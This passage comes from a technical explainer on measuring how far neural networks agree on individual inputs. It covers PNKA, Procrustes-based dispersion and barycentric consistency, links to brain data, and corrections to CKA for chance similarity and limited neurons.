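The final set contains two inputs that PNKA scores at 0. Inputs 5 and 8 are the same distance apart in both networks, and so are 6 and 7, so the set 1, 3, 6, 7 would also have a correlation of 1. The disagreement appears only when a set contains 5 and either 6 or 7, because 5 coincides with 6 in one network and with 7 in the other.

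The method therefore returns a set in which each input's membership depends on the other members, rather than measuring a property of input 5 itself. Saha and colleagues object to it because the same input can look highly consistent or highly divergent depending on the inputs around it. This matters less when the set is meant for a further experiment, such as showing the chosen sentences to people in a scanner. But it would be a mistake to examine each selected sentence for what makes it "agreeable" without checking that it is also selected in other searches.

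### Distance from a consensus

Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured each input's *dispersion*, which is how far its representations in the different networks lie from a consensus. They used Generalized Procrustes Analysis, a 1975 method that extends Procrustes alignment from two matrices to any number.

They first centered each network's matrix, added columns of zeros to the narrower ones so that all had the same width, and divided each by its Frobenius norm. The zeros don't change any distances. For N networks with matrices X₁ to X_N, the analysis then looks for orthogonal matrices T₁ to T_N and a consensus matrix C that minimise

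Σ_p ‖X_pT_p − C‖².

Each half of this problem is easy if the other half is fixed. Given the rotations, the best consensus is the average of the rotated matrices. Given the consensus, one can align each network separately. Expanding the square gives

‖XT − C‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖C‖² − 2 tr(TᵀXᵀC),

so the best T is the one that makes the trace largest. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀC is UΣVᵀ, the solution is T = UVᵀ. One alternates between the two steps until the consensus settles.

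The dispersion of input j in network p is the distance that remains,

r_pj = ‖(X_pT_p)ⱼ − Cⱼ‖,

where the subscript j picks out a row. A small value means that network p represents the input much as the consensus does. Hosseini and colleagues had four vision networks, which gave them four distances for each of 1,024 images, and they summarised these in two ways. One was the mean. The other was each image's position along the first principal component of the table of distances, which they considered more robust because a single unusual network can distort a mean. It isn't clear that the principal component avoids this problem. A network whose distances vary much more than the others' will also dominate the first component, unless one first puts the four columns on the same scale.

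The consensus also depends on which networks are in the pool, because it is an average and an approach shared by two related networks shifts it towards them. Two of the four networks were versions of the same image-text model, CLIP, one of them with extra training on ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues tested how far dispersion depended on individual networks by leaving each one out in turn, computing dispersion from the other three, and then aligning the omitted network with the consensus of those three. An image's dispersion modestly predicted the omitted network's distance from that consensus, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.43.

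That test uses a new network but the same images. The main analysis also scores the images used to find the rotations, and a rotation in 1,536 dimensions has almost 1.2 million free parameters. The fit will therefore tend to make the distances smaller than they would be for new images.

Finally, dispersion depends on how far an input lies from the average. If two networks disagree by the same angle about two inputs, the input farther from the average has the larger distance from the consensus. Dividing each matrix by its norm makes the networks comparable in overall scale but doesn't remove these differences between inputs. It also makes all the distances shrink as the set grows, so raw dispersion values are comparable within an analysis but not between sets of different sizes. With 1,024 images, for example, the typical length of a row is 1/√1,024, or about 0.03.

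### Learning the rotations on other inputs

Saha and colleagues use the same alternating alignment in their *barycentric consistency* score, named after the barycenter, or average, that serves as the consensus. The main change is that they learn the rotations on one set of inputs and score another. In most of their vision experiments, they learned the rotations on 45,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and scored the other 5,000.

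A practitioner would proceed as follows:

1. Run every network in the pool on the training inputs, and add columns of zeros where needed to give all the matrices the same width.
2. Take the average of the matrices as the first consensus.
3. Align each network with the consensus, recompute the average, and repeat until it hardly changes.
4. Run the networks on the new inputs and apply the rotations from step 3 without refitting them.
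5. For each new input, compute the cosine between its rotated representations in every pair of networks, and average the results.

With zₚⱼ for the rotated representation of input j in network p, the score is

Sⱼ = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_{p≠q} cos(zₚⱼ, z_qⱼ).

Before using the scores, one should check that the rotations work on new inputs. Saha and colleagues did this by retrieval, taking a new image's rotated representation in one network and finding the nearest representation in another, which should belong to the same image. Across 21 supervised vision networks, the match was correct for 64% to 87% of images, depending on the network, compared with one in 5,000 by chance.

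The score resembles dispersion more closely than the formulas suggest. If every rotated representation had length 1, the mean squared distance from the pool's average would be exactly (N − 1)/N × (1 − Sⱼ), so the two measures would rank the inputs in exactly opposite order. In practice, the lengths vary, and the measures treat them differently. Suppose two networks place an input very near the average but in opposite directions. Its dispersion is tiny, because both representations are close to the consensus, but its cosine is −1. Dispersion can therefore suggest agreement just because an input barely activates the networks, and the cosine can be extreme for the same input despite the weak activity.

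Saha and colleagues mention neither centering nor scaling in their method section, but both can affect the scores. Suppose we added 10 to unit 1 of both networks in the eight-input example and skipped centering. Input 6 would be (10, 1) in X and (10, −1) in Y, and the cosine would be 0.98, although the networks disagree completely about the only unit on which this input differs from the average. Scaling matters because the consensus is an average of activations, so a network with very large activations would influence it most. It is safest to center each network's activations and divide them by their norm, using means and norms from the training inputs. Using the means of the new inputs would make their scores depend on each other again.

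### Does the score depend on the surrounding inputs?

Saha and colleagues describe their score as independent of the surrounding stimulus set, which is true only once the rotations are fixed. The formula for Sⱼ then uses only the representations of input j, so adding or removing other new inputs cannot change it. But the rotations come from a set of inputs, and a different training set can give different rotations.

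Saha and colleagues tested this in their appendix. They scored new images of birds with rotations learned from bird images alone and with rotations learned from all categories, and did the same for animals. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, so adding unrelated categories to the training set made little difference. But when they left the tested category out of the training set, the scores were largely uncorrelated with those obtained when it was included. They conclude that the method does not generalise reliably to images far from the training set.

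The eight-input example suggests why. Suppose we compare network X with an exact copy of itself and learn the rotation from inputs 1 to 4. Unit 2 is zero for all of these inputs, so keeping its sign and flipping it fit them equally well. Inputs 5 to 8 all have a cosine of 1 if the sign is kept and −1 if it is flipped, so two identical networks could appear to disagree completely about every new input. Real birds presumably differ from each other along directions in which cars and furniture hardly vary, so the rotation of those directions is close to arbitrary. With hundreds of such directions, the result would typically be a mixture of signs and angles, and the scores would have little relation to the correct ones.

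A caption in the same appendix gives a more favourable impression. Saha and colleagues learned rotations on ImageNet and applied them to THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 images of everyday objects. For each dataset, they correlated the image scores from each pair of model pools to get a table of how closely the pools agree about which images are consistent. The two tables had a correlation of about 0.99, which the caption presents as strong generalisation.

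This is evidence that the relations between pools carry over, but it doesn't establish that the score of any particular image does. A direct test would compare the scores of THINGS images under rotations learned from ImageNet with their scores under rotations learned from THINGS. Everyday objects also overlap heavily with ImageNet's categories, which makes this an easier case than leaving all birds out of the training set. One should learn the rotations from inputs that include the kind one wants to score, and describe that training set along with the results.

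### Directions that the networks don't share

Including the right inputs doesn't solve every problem with rotation. In the original example, with all eight inputs in the training set, the matrix that determines the rotation is

XᵀY = (12, 0; 0, 0),

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Unit 1 has a shared signal of 12, while the two versions of unit 2 are uncorrelated and contribute zero. The best rotation must therefore keep unit 1 as it is, but it can keep or flip the sign of unit 2 in network X without changing the total distance between the networks. The two choices lead to different scores for the last four inputs.

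| Inputs | PNKA | Cosine with the sign kept | Cosine with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Dispersion has the same problem. After each matrix is divided by its norm of 4, two of the last four inputs are at distance 0 from the consensus, as if the networks agreed on them perfectly, and the other two are at distance 0.25. The sign determines which two are at distance 0.

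A program would return only one of these answers, without warning that there are others. When the first consensus is the average of the raw matrices, as in the procedure of Saha and colleagues, the alignment keeps the units' original signs, and inputs 5 and 8 score 1. If we had first reversed the sign of unit 2 throughout network X, inputs 6 and 7 would have scored 1 instead. This reversal is a reflection, one of the transformations that the alignment is supposed to make irrelevant.

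PNKA avoids the arbitrary choice because it weights directions differently. Write x and y for the rows of X and Y that belong to input i. Row i of K is xXᵀ and row i of L is yYᵀ, so the numerator of PNKA is

Kᵢ · Lᵢ = xXᵀYyᵀ = xUΣVᵀyᵀ,

where UΣVᵀ is now the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. Aligning X with Y and taking the dot product of the two representations gives xUVᵀyᵀ instead. The only difference is the matrix Σ, which contains the strength of the signal that the networks share along each pair of matched directions. PNKA multiplies each direction by this strength, so a direction with no shared signal adds nothing to the numerator. Procrustes alignment discards the strengths and gives a direction that the networks share strongly no more weight than one whose match is arbitrary.

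Two directions in real networks will hardly ever have a correlation of exactly zero, so the best rotation is usually unique, but it may still depend on a few inputs close to the average. Adding two inputs to the example, at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) in both networks, would break the tie and give inputs 5 and 8 a cosine of 1. If the signs of the two new inputs were reversed in one network, inputs 6 and 7 would have a cosine of 1 instead. The PNKA scores of inputs 5 to 8 would change by only about 0.005 in either case.

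PNKA's weighting has a drawback too, because it makes the score insensitive to disagreement along directions with little variance. This is why PNKA was 0.99 in the earlier example even though the nearest neighbours differed. Aligned cosines give such directions more influence, which is useful if the networks do share them. To test whether aligned scores are stable, one can repeat the alignment after randomly rotating each network's representations or drawing a different sample of training inputs. In the eight-input example, random rotations would make the scores of the last four inputs switch between 1 and −1. Averaging over the two equally good alignments would give each of these inputs a score of 0, the same as PNKA.

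### Pairs, pools and new inputs

The methods also differ in how many networks they handle at once and in what happens when new inputs arrive.

| Method | Networks compared | Result for an input | Which other inputs affect it | Use on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNKA | a pair | cosine between two rows of similarities | all inputs in the set | recompute, or keep a fixed reference set |
| Swapping | a pool | in or out of the selected set | the other members of the set and the candidates for exchange | search again |
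| Procrustes dispersion | a pool | distance from the consensus | all inputs in the set, through the means, norms and rotations | refit, or apply the old rotations |
| Barycentric consistency | a pool | mean cosine over pairs of networks | the training inputs | apply the old rotations |

Saha and colleagues criticize PNKA because it compares two networks at a time and requires recomputing the similarity matrices for new inputs, but both limitations can be avoided. One can average PNKA over all pairs in a pool, which means 210 pairs for 21 networks. One can also score a new input against a fixed reference set by centering its activations x and y with the reference set's means, computing xXᵀYyᵀ, and dividing by the lengths of xXᵀ and yYᵀ. This requires storing only XᵀX, XᵀY and YᵀY, whose sizes depend on the layer widths, not the number of inputs. As with barycentric consistency, new inputs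 then don't affect each other's scores, and the reference set takes the place of the training set.

A poor reference set would still be a problem. If the reference set contains only inputs 1 to 4, input 5 has zero similarity to all of them, so its PNKA is 0/0, which is undefined. This is at least easier to notice than a cosine of −1 between two identical networks. With real activations, the similarities would be small rather than exactly zero, and dividing by their norm would produce a score that looks normal. Checking the norms before dividing would show which new inputs have almost no similarity to any reference input.

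## Which inputs networks agree on

Two image classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights usually get a high set-level score, with linear CKA above 0.9 in the layer just before the output. Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to test whether such networks agree equally about every image. They trained three pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored the 10,000 test images for each pair. Most images scored high, but on average about 710 per pair scored below 0.85. The two networks in a pair were most likely to disagree about the class of these images, and they misclassified most of them.

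To interpret that cutoff, suppose each network places all images of a class at the same point, and the ten points are equally far apart. The first network places a new photograph with the cats. The photograph's PNKA is 0.85 if the second network places it 37% of the way from the cats to the dogs, 0.67 if halfway, and −0.11 if with the dogs. A score below 0.85 therefore suggests that one network places the image a good part of the way towards another class. Only one linear step separates this layer from the predictions, so a link between low scores and different predictions is almost guaranteed. Finding the same link in an early layer would be more informative, but Kolling and colleagues scored only this layer.

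They also altered 10% of the test images. The altered images got lower scores than the rest, which fits the idea that networks agree on inputs like their training images and diverge on unfamiliar ones. One type of alteration, adversarial changes, isn't a fair test of this idea, though. These small changes are calculated to mislead one of the two networks in the pair, so they could separate the networks even if unfamiliarity had no effect.

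### Inputs affected by a change to a model

Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to compare GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, with three versions modified to try to remove gender stereotypes. In all three versions, the words that changed the most were those with a gender in their definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress". These words would be expected to stay much the same, while stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "nurse" changed the most.

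To see how they had changed, Kolling and colleagues measured each word's position along the direction between "he" and "she". Two of the versions mostly made words like "waitress" more strongly gendered and changed the stereotyped words little. Both also did well on a benchmark that requires telling the two kinds of word apart, which is easier if one kind becomes more strongly gendered. The benchmark result alone would have suggested that the stereotypes had weakened.

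A similar comparison shows what a single unit contributes to a layer. Kolling and colleagues removed one unit at a time from a ResNet-18 and looked at which images' representations changed the most. For many units, these images came mainly from one or two classes. A linear classifier that used only the 50 units most associated with cats recognised 98.3% of cats, compared with 82.2% for 50 random units. A classifier that answers "cat" more often would also recognise more cats, so the result would be more convincing alongside the number of other animals mistaken for cats.

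### Agreement across differently built pools

Because scores from one pair of networks could reflect that pair's quirks, Saha and colleagues computed barycentric consistency for many pools of models and checked whether the same images scored high in each. The scores were highly correlated between convolutional networks and transformers, between supervised and self-supervised networks, and between small and large networks. For example, transformers also tend to disagree on the images on which convolutional networks disagree.

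Some of these pools share members, which makes part of the correlation automatic. For example, the large pool includes two of the five ResNets in the ResNet pool. The comparison between ResNets and vision transformers has no such overlap, so it is stronger evidence. The comparison by size may also be affected by an error. Saha and colleagues define the large pool as eight networks from several families, but the alignment results in their appendix for "big" models are identical to those for seven supervised transformers.

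Agreement scores from pools of untrained vision networks were largely uncorrelated with those from trained ones. This suggests that agreement depends on what networks learn, not simply on the image or the architecture. The correlation could also be low because the untrained networks' scores are mostly noise. Checking whether two separate untrained pools give similar scores would help test this.

For language models, the correlations between pools were more moderate, and the scores of trained and untrained models were weakly positively correlated. Saha and colleagues suggest that some of the pattern is present before training, perhaps because of how the models split text into tokens.

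### Typical images and shared labels

The images with the highest consistency look like textbook examples of their category, while those with the lowest are cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. Saha and colleagues confirmed this impression by showing that consistency is strongly correlated with *prototypicality*, which measures how close an image's representation is to the average of its category.

Much of this correlation may follow from agreement about categories alone. Suppose two aligned networks share the average representation of a category, m, and an image deviates from it by w in one network and by an unrelated vector of the same length in the other. If the deviations are at right angles to m and to each other, the cosine between the two representations is

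‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖w‖²).

The cosine is 0.8 if the deviation is half as long as m, and 0.2 if it is twice as long. Typical images would score higher even if the networks agreed only on where the categories lie. Subtracting the category averages before computing the scores would test for further agreement.

Saha and colleagues also related consistency to *dichotomous data difficulty*, an idea from *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021). The name refers to a split in ImageNet's validation set between images that nearly every model classifies correctly and images that nearly every model gets wrong. Meding and colleagues first trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 with different settings, such as the optimiser, the learning rate and the order of the training data. Their average accuracy was 69%, but all 13 were right on the same 48.2% of the images and wrong on the same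 14.3%. If every image had been equally hard and the models had made independent mistakes, all 13 would have been right together on only 0.69¹³, or 0.8%, of the images and wrong together on almost none.

The pattern was similar for 11 much more varied models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP. Meding and colleagues classed 46.0% of the images as trivial and 11.5% as impossible, allowing for one model that differed from the rest. The remaining 42.5% accounted for most of the differences between models.

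Removing the trivial and impossible images sharply reduced the overlap between different models' errors, in many cases to about the level expected by chance. The paper concludes that these images had hidden real differences between the models. But part of the drop results automatically from how the images were selected. With only two models, removing every image that both get right or both get wrong would leave only images on which they disagree. This effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models, but testing the remaining images on models not used to select them would avoid it.

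Saha and colleagues instead counted how many models gave an image the same label, whether or not the label was correct, much as Cheung and colleagues did to find their least-agreed images. If every model called a husky a wolf, the image would be impossible by Meding and colleagues' measure but would have perfect agreement by Saha and colleagues' measure. Consistency rose with this count. The result links agreement inside the networks to agreement in their answers, but it leaves open whether networks also represent an image alike when they all make the same mistake.

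### Do people find the same images easy?

People can usually tell which images are easy for networks to classify. Meding and colleagues showed people a trivial and an impossible image side by side and asked which would be easier for a network to classify. Participants were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the least accurate person scored 72%.

In a second experiment, eight people described 100 images of each of the three kinds. Models correctly classified 64% of images with a clear main category and 37% of images without one. Accuracy was 61% for objects presented normally and 34% for objects presented very oddly. No single feature explained the difference between the three kinds of image.

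Saha and colleagues found no significant relation between consistency and three human measures for photographs from THINGS: how well people remember an image, how consistently they name the object in it, and how easily they recognise it. They conclude that consistency has more to do with difficulty for models than with human perception.

The two studies' results may differ because of the images they used. Meding and colleagues compared the two extremes of a varied collection, whereas THINGS consists of high-quality photographs chosen to show particular objects. If people can easily recognise nearly all of them, there is little variation in human difficulty to relate to consistency. The rotations also came from ImageNet, so the scores may be unreliable for objects that ImageNet lacks. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that human difficulty doesn't matter. Scoring Meding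 and colleagues' trivial and impossible images for consistency would be a more direct test.

### Predictable sentences

A single measure of difficulty can't capture all the ways sentences differ. Saha and colleagues used 1,500 six-word sentences. Earlier researchers had selected a third of them to produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. The most consistent sentences described everyday actions and places, such as someone walking back or going into the living room. The least consistent included technical statements, fragments and text written for search engines.

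To separate the possible causes, Saha and colleagues computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables are related after removing what other variables can explain. The values below are averages over four pools of language models.

| Property of the sentence | Partial correlation with consistency |
|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.19 |
| Refers to people's thoughts or intentions | 0.15 |
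| Easy to picture | 0.14 |
| Refers to places | 0.09 |
| Frequency in everyday language | about 0.04 |
| Positive or negative emotion | about 0 |
| Emotional arousal | −0.09 |
| Plausibility | −0.13 |

Predictability here is the probability that GPT2-XL, an older language model, gives to the sentence. It had the largest effect, but a partial correlation of 0.19 explains less than 4% of the variation that remains after accounting for the other properties. The negative value for plausibility applies when comparing sentences that are equally predictable and similar in the other respects. Plausible sentences may well have high consistency overall, because they tend to be predictable. Since these properties are so closely related, small changes in how one measures them could change the individual values.

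### From pictures to captions

If vision networks agree on an image because it has a clear subject, language models might represent its caption in a similar way. To test this, Hosseini and colleagues ranked their Wikipedia images by dispersion across the four vision networks. They then compared each vision network's representations of the images with 12 language models' representations of the captions, using a variant of CKA that counts only each input's ten nearest neighbours.

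Alignment was up to twice as high for images with low dispersion as for random or high-dispersion images. The effect doesn't depend entirely on choosing extreme sets. When Hosseini and colleagues left out only the quarter of images with the highest dispersion, alignment rose for every pairing of a vision network and a language model. Leaving out the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it.

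Two of the vision networks were versions of CLIP, which learned from captions, so the consensus may already contain some information from language. But alignment also roughly doubled for DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. When each network was left out in turn, dispersion predicted the distances of one CLIP version best, with a correlation of 0.43, and those of DINOv2 worst, with 0.21. Even the higher correlation accounts for only 18% of the variation between images. The other CLIP version reached only 0.26, so having another version of CLIP in the pool didn't guarantee a high correlation.

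The captions may explain part of the doubling. A Wikipedia caption can name a village or a politician without describing the picture. If pictures with a clear subject tend to have more descriptive captions, language models would match those pictures better for reasons that have little to do with the vision networks' agreement. Researchers could address both problems by repeating the comparison with captions written to describe each picture and with a consensus from networks that never learned from text.

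Saha and colleagues did use descriptive captions in a related experiment. They aligned two vision networks trained only on images and two language models by fitting rotations to 800 pairs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. On 200 new pairs, the aligned networks found the right image for 54.0% of the captions and CLIP for 52.5%, a difference of three captions. The aligned networks found the right caption for 41.5% of the images and CLIP for 58.0%.

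The similarity scores for individual image–caption pairs also correlated with human judgments of how well the caption fits. On a separate set of rated pairs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for CLIP. Agreement between networks trained separately on pictures and text can therefore match human judgments of a particular image and caption, even though consistency among vision networks had no significant relation to the human measures in THINGS.

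### Agreement among networks and agreement with brains

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues used their search by swapping to find sets of sentences and images on which networks agree or disagree, then compared the networks with human brain responses to those sets. For both language and vision, networks matched the brain better on the high-agreement sets. They conclude that capable networks and brains converge on the same representations.

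In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reached a similar conclusion by studying dimensions instead of inputs. The dimensions shared across vision networks also best matched human brain scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This independently supports a link between agreement among networks and similarity to the brain, although a similarity measure that gives most of its weight to a few large dimensions would also change little when the rest are removed.

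Some link between the two kinds of agreement is a mathematical necessity. Suppose we compare N networks with a brain by RSA, using the Pearson correlation, and the networks' mean RSA score with one another is A. After centering each list of distances and scaling it to length 1, every correlation is a dot product. The networks' mean correlation with the brain is then exactly

r × √((1 + (N − 1)A)/N),

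where r is the brain's correlation with the average of the networks' lists. The square root is the length of that average, which shrinks when the lists point in different directions. With ten networks, it is 0.91 if A is 0.8 and 0.44 if A is 0.1. The mean match with the brain would therefore fall by about half from a high-agreement set to a low-agreement one, even if the brain matched the networks' average equally well on both. To show that the brain is closer to what networks have in common when they agree, one would need to compare r itself between the sets.

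Saha and colleagues asked whether the images on which networks agree are also those on which people's brains agree. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which volunteers viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner over 30 to 40 sessions. Four volunteers saw the same 1,000 photographs. They treated each person's version of a brain region as a separate network and aligned these networks with rotations in the usual way. With the rotations fixed, they could match a new image across people 12% to 26% of the time, depending on the region, compared with 1% by chance.

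The resulting scores were similar among early visual areas, which respond to features such as edges, and among higher visual areas, but less similar between the two groups. The scores had little correlation with those from artificial networks such as ResNets, even in the higher areas, whose role in recognising objects is closest to what the networks learn to do.

This result is compatible with the finding of Hosseini, Casto and colleagues. On a typical photograph of a dog, networks may agree with one another and match the average brain fairly well. On a cluttered street scene, networks may disagree while people's brains still respond alike. Networks would match the brain better on the dog photograph, but agreement among networks would not predict agreement among people. The formula above does not limit how much people agree with each other.

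Noise could also explain the low correlation. If two scores have reliabilities a and b (the correlation each would have with a repeated measurement of itself), random noise multiplies the correlation between them by √(ab). With reliabilities of 0.2 for the brain scores and 0.9 for the network scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.21. The similar scores in neighbouring brain areas don't rule this out, because those areas belong to the same four people. If someone's attention wandered during one photograph, several areas could be affected at once. Computing the scores separately for two pairs of people would give a better estimate of reliability.

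The disagreement is part of a wider debate between proponents and critics of universal representations, who had a session at CCN (2025), a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience. One question there was whether features that networks don't share are necessarily different from the brain's. A decisive experiment would measure agreement among networks, among people, and between the two, using the same images and the same score. It would also correct for noise and choose the images using networks that aren't in the comparison. If agreement among people still had no relation to agreement among networks, it would be hard to defend the claim that people and networks converge for the same reasons.

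### Hard problems for language models

Most image results suggest that networks agree on easy inputs, but Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models agree more on hard reasoning problems than on easy ones. They gave 14 models 800 problems from four benchmarks and grouped the problems by how many models solved them. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest neighbours also overlapped more on the hard problems, and two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters showed a similar difference in CKA.

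The result is less consistent when one looks at each benchmark separately.

| Benchmark | Content | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | completing everyday scenes | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | −0.122 |

The difference is negligible for HellaSwag and reversed for mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models have to work alike on arithmetic problems because there are few correct methods, but they note that this explanation needs independent testing. The four differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all problems together. The hard and easy groups may contain different mixtures of benchmarks, so CKA may be higher for one group just because all the models separate mathematics from everyday scenes.

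Usama and Chang found that CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906), and highest when both were wrong (0.959). In contrast, Kolling and colleagues found that images with different predictions had less similar representations. One difference between the studies is that Kolling and colleagues looked just before the output, whereas Usama and Chang averaged this comparison over the middle layers, where a model may have represented the question without settling on an answer. In a separate analysis, CKA was 0.875 before the layer at which a classifier could first predict whether the model would be right, and 0.274 after it.

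Usama and Chang also tested whether what the models share affects their answers. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was right 66% of the time on other models, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers, depending on the test. These results are weak evidence that the models share information about correctness or that they use it.

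Usama and Chang's study doesn't directly contradict what Saha and colleagues found for sentences, because a problem can be hard to solve and still consist of very predictable words. The scores also differ, since Usama and Chang computed CKA for whole groups of problems rather than for each problem. The two results would be comparable if researchers learned rotations from a broad sample of problems and then scored new ones individually, within each benchmark and at similar levels of predictability.

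High CKA on hard problems may also mean that the models have processed them less. Usama and Chang found that attention was more spread out over the text on problems that fewer models solved, and they propose that this makes the models' representations more alike. Their comparison with untrained models fits this idea. Mean CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights but only 0.612 between trained ones, so language models can have high CKA before any training.

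## Checking a score against chance and network size

The raw similarity score expected by chance varies. If we shuffle the rows of network Y in the eight-input example, each row of X is paired with the row of a random input. Any remaining similarity is due to chance, but linear CKA still averages 0.23. A score of 0.23 on these eight inputs would therefore be no evidence of similarity, though on 10,000 inputs it could be strong evidence.

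### Why unrelated data score above zero

The numerator of linear CKA sums the squared dot products between each unit's column of activations in one network and each unit's column in the other. Two unrelated columns rarely have a dot product of exactly zero, and squaring makes any chance deviation, positive or negative, increase the numerator. Over n inputs, the squared correlation between two shuffled columns averages 1/(n − 1). That is small, but two layers of 1,000 units each have a million pairs of columns, so these chance contributions add up.

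Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles. It is

√(d_X d_Y) / (n − 1),

where d_X and d_Y are the participation ratios of the two layers, the same effective number of directions that appeared in the analysis of moved points. Both are 16²/160 = 1.6 in the eight-input example, which gives 1.6/7 = 0.23. Chance similarity thus grows with the number of directions a layer uses and shrinks as one adds inputs.

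In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) used random numbers to show that CKA can be high even when neither matrix contains any information about the other. They compared a matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with others that had the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 units. An approximation they cite puts CKA at about 0.07 for 10 units, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. If both matrices had 250,000 units, CKA would exceed 0.99 by the same approximation.

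### The unbiased estimator

Much of this accidental similarity comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, which are never negative and so add to the score however unrelated the networks are. The unbiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, sets both diagonals to zero and adjusts the centering to match. With rᵢ for the sum of row i after this step and t for the sum of the whole matrix, each entry off the diagonal becomes

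K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Unbiased (or "debiased") CKA is the cosine between the two resulting matrices. It can be negative, and Shi and colleagues show that its average over all shuffles is exactly zero. Its standard deviation over shuffles is √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.22 for eight inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024. In the eight-input example, the correction lowers CKA from 0.90 to 0.86.

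The correction made a larger difference to real data. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the brain activity of people looking at pictures of objects. One dataset came from fMRI, which measures blood flow, and the other from MEG, which measures magnetic fields around the head. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the original fMRI data than for the same data with the pictures shuffled, and for MEG the two scores were the same. Unbiased CKA was about zero for all the shuffled data. For the original data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and zero for MEG. It also showed a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. Ordinary CKA hid this pattern, probably in part because the average size of the areas ranged from 112 to 997 voxels.

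Murphy and colleagues found that shuffled brain recordings and random numbers of the same shape gave different scores, and suggested that ordinary CKA is sensitive to some general structure of brain responses. The formula for the average chance score suggests a simpler explanation, which is that real recordings have a lower chance level because they vary along fewer directions than random numbers do.

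### When only some units are available

Missing units cause the opposite error, a score that is too low. A neuroscientist may record a few dozen neurons out of millions, which makes the dot products between inputs noisy. The noise leaves CKA's numerator right on average but inflates the norm in its denominator. The unbiased estimator doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for the number of inputs.

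Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the loss by showing that the estimated principal directions mix when there are few neurons, so only those with the most variance remain recognisable. This can change which of two models scores as more similar to the brain. In a simulation with 200 stimuli and 30 recorded neurons, one model mainly shared the brain's first three directions and another mainly shared the next three. The second model was more similar to the full population, but the first got the higher SVCCA score.

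Their correction assumes that the variances of the directions follow a power law and that averaging over repeated trials has removed most of the measurement noise. It estimates how steeply the variances fall, calculates how much mixing to expect, and searches for the true overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulations where the true similarity was 1, the estimate came close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. When Kang and colleagues applied the method to 20 of 103 neurons from V2, an early visual area in monkeys, it consistently raised the models' estimated similarity to the brain, but the true values for the full population are unknown.

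### Calibration by shuffling

A correction derived for CKA does not work for other scores or account for the common practice of comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, and the highest of 576 scores tends to be high even if all the similarity is due to chance. Deeper networks have more pairs, and they also tend to be wider, which raises the score each pair would get by chance.

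Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, handle both problems by recomputing whatever number one intends to report on shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Recompute every pair and keep the maximum again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 200.
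4. Sort the shuffled maxima together with s, and take as the threshold c the value that 95% of them do not exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values.
5. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything typical of shuffled data becomes 0. One can also report a p-value, calculated by adding one to the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as s and dividing the sum by 201. For a single pair of layers, the same steps apply without taking the maximum.

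The eight-input example is small enough to cover all 40,320 possible shuffles.

| Linear CKA after shuffling | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 2.7% |
| 0.55 | 5.1% |
| 0.40 | 13.3% |
| less than 0.40 | 78.4% |

Only 3.2% of the shuffles score above 0.55, so the threshold is 0.55 and the calibrated score is (0.90 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) = 0.78. This is lower than the unbiased score of 0.86 because calibration subtracts a value near the top of the chance distribution, while the unbiased estimator removes that distribution's average. A raw score of 0.5 on these inputs would become 0.

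Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on networks whose layers contained only random numbers. The maximum CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, while the calibrated maximum stayed level. When they instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, it still grew with depth. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a set contains several frames from each of many videos, for example, the shuffle must preserve this grouping.

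### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

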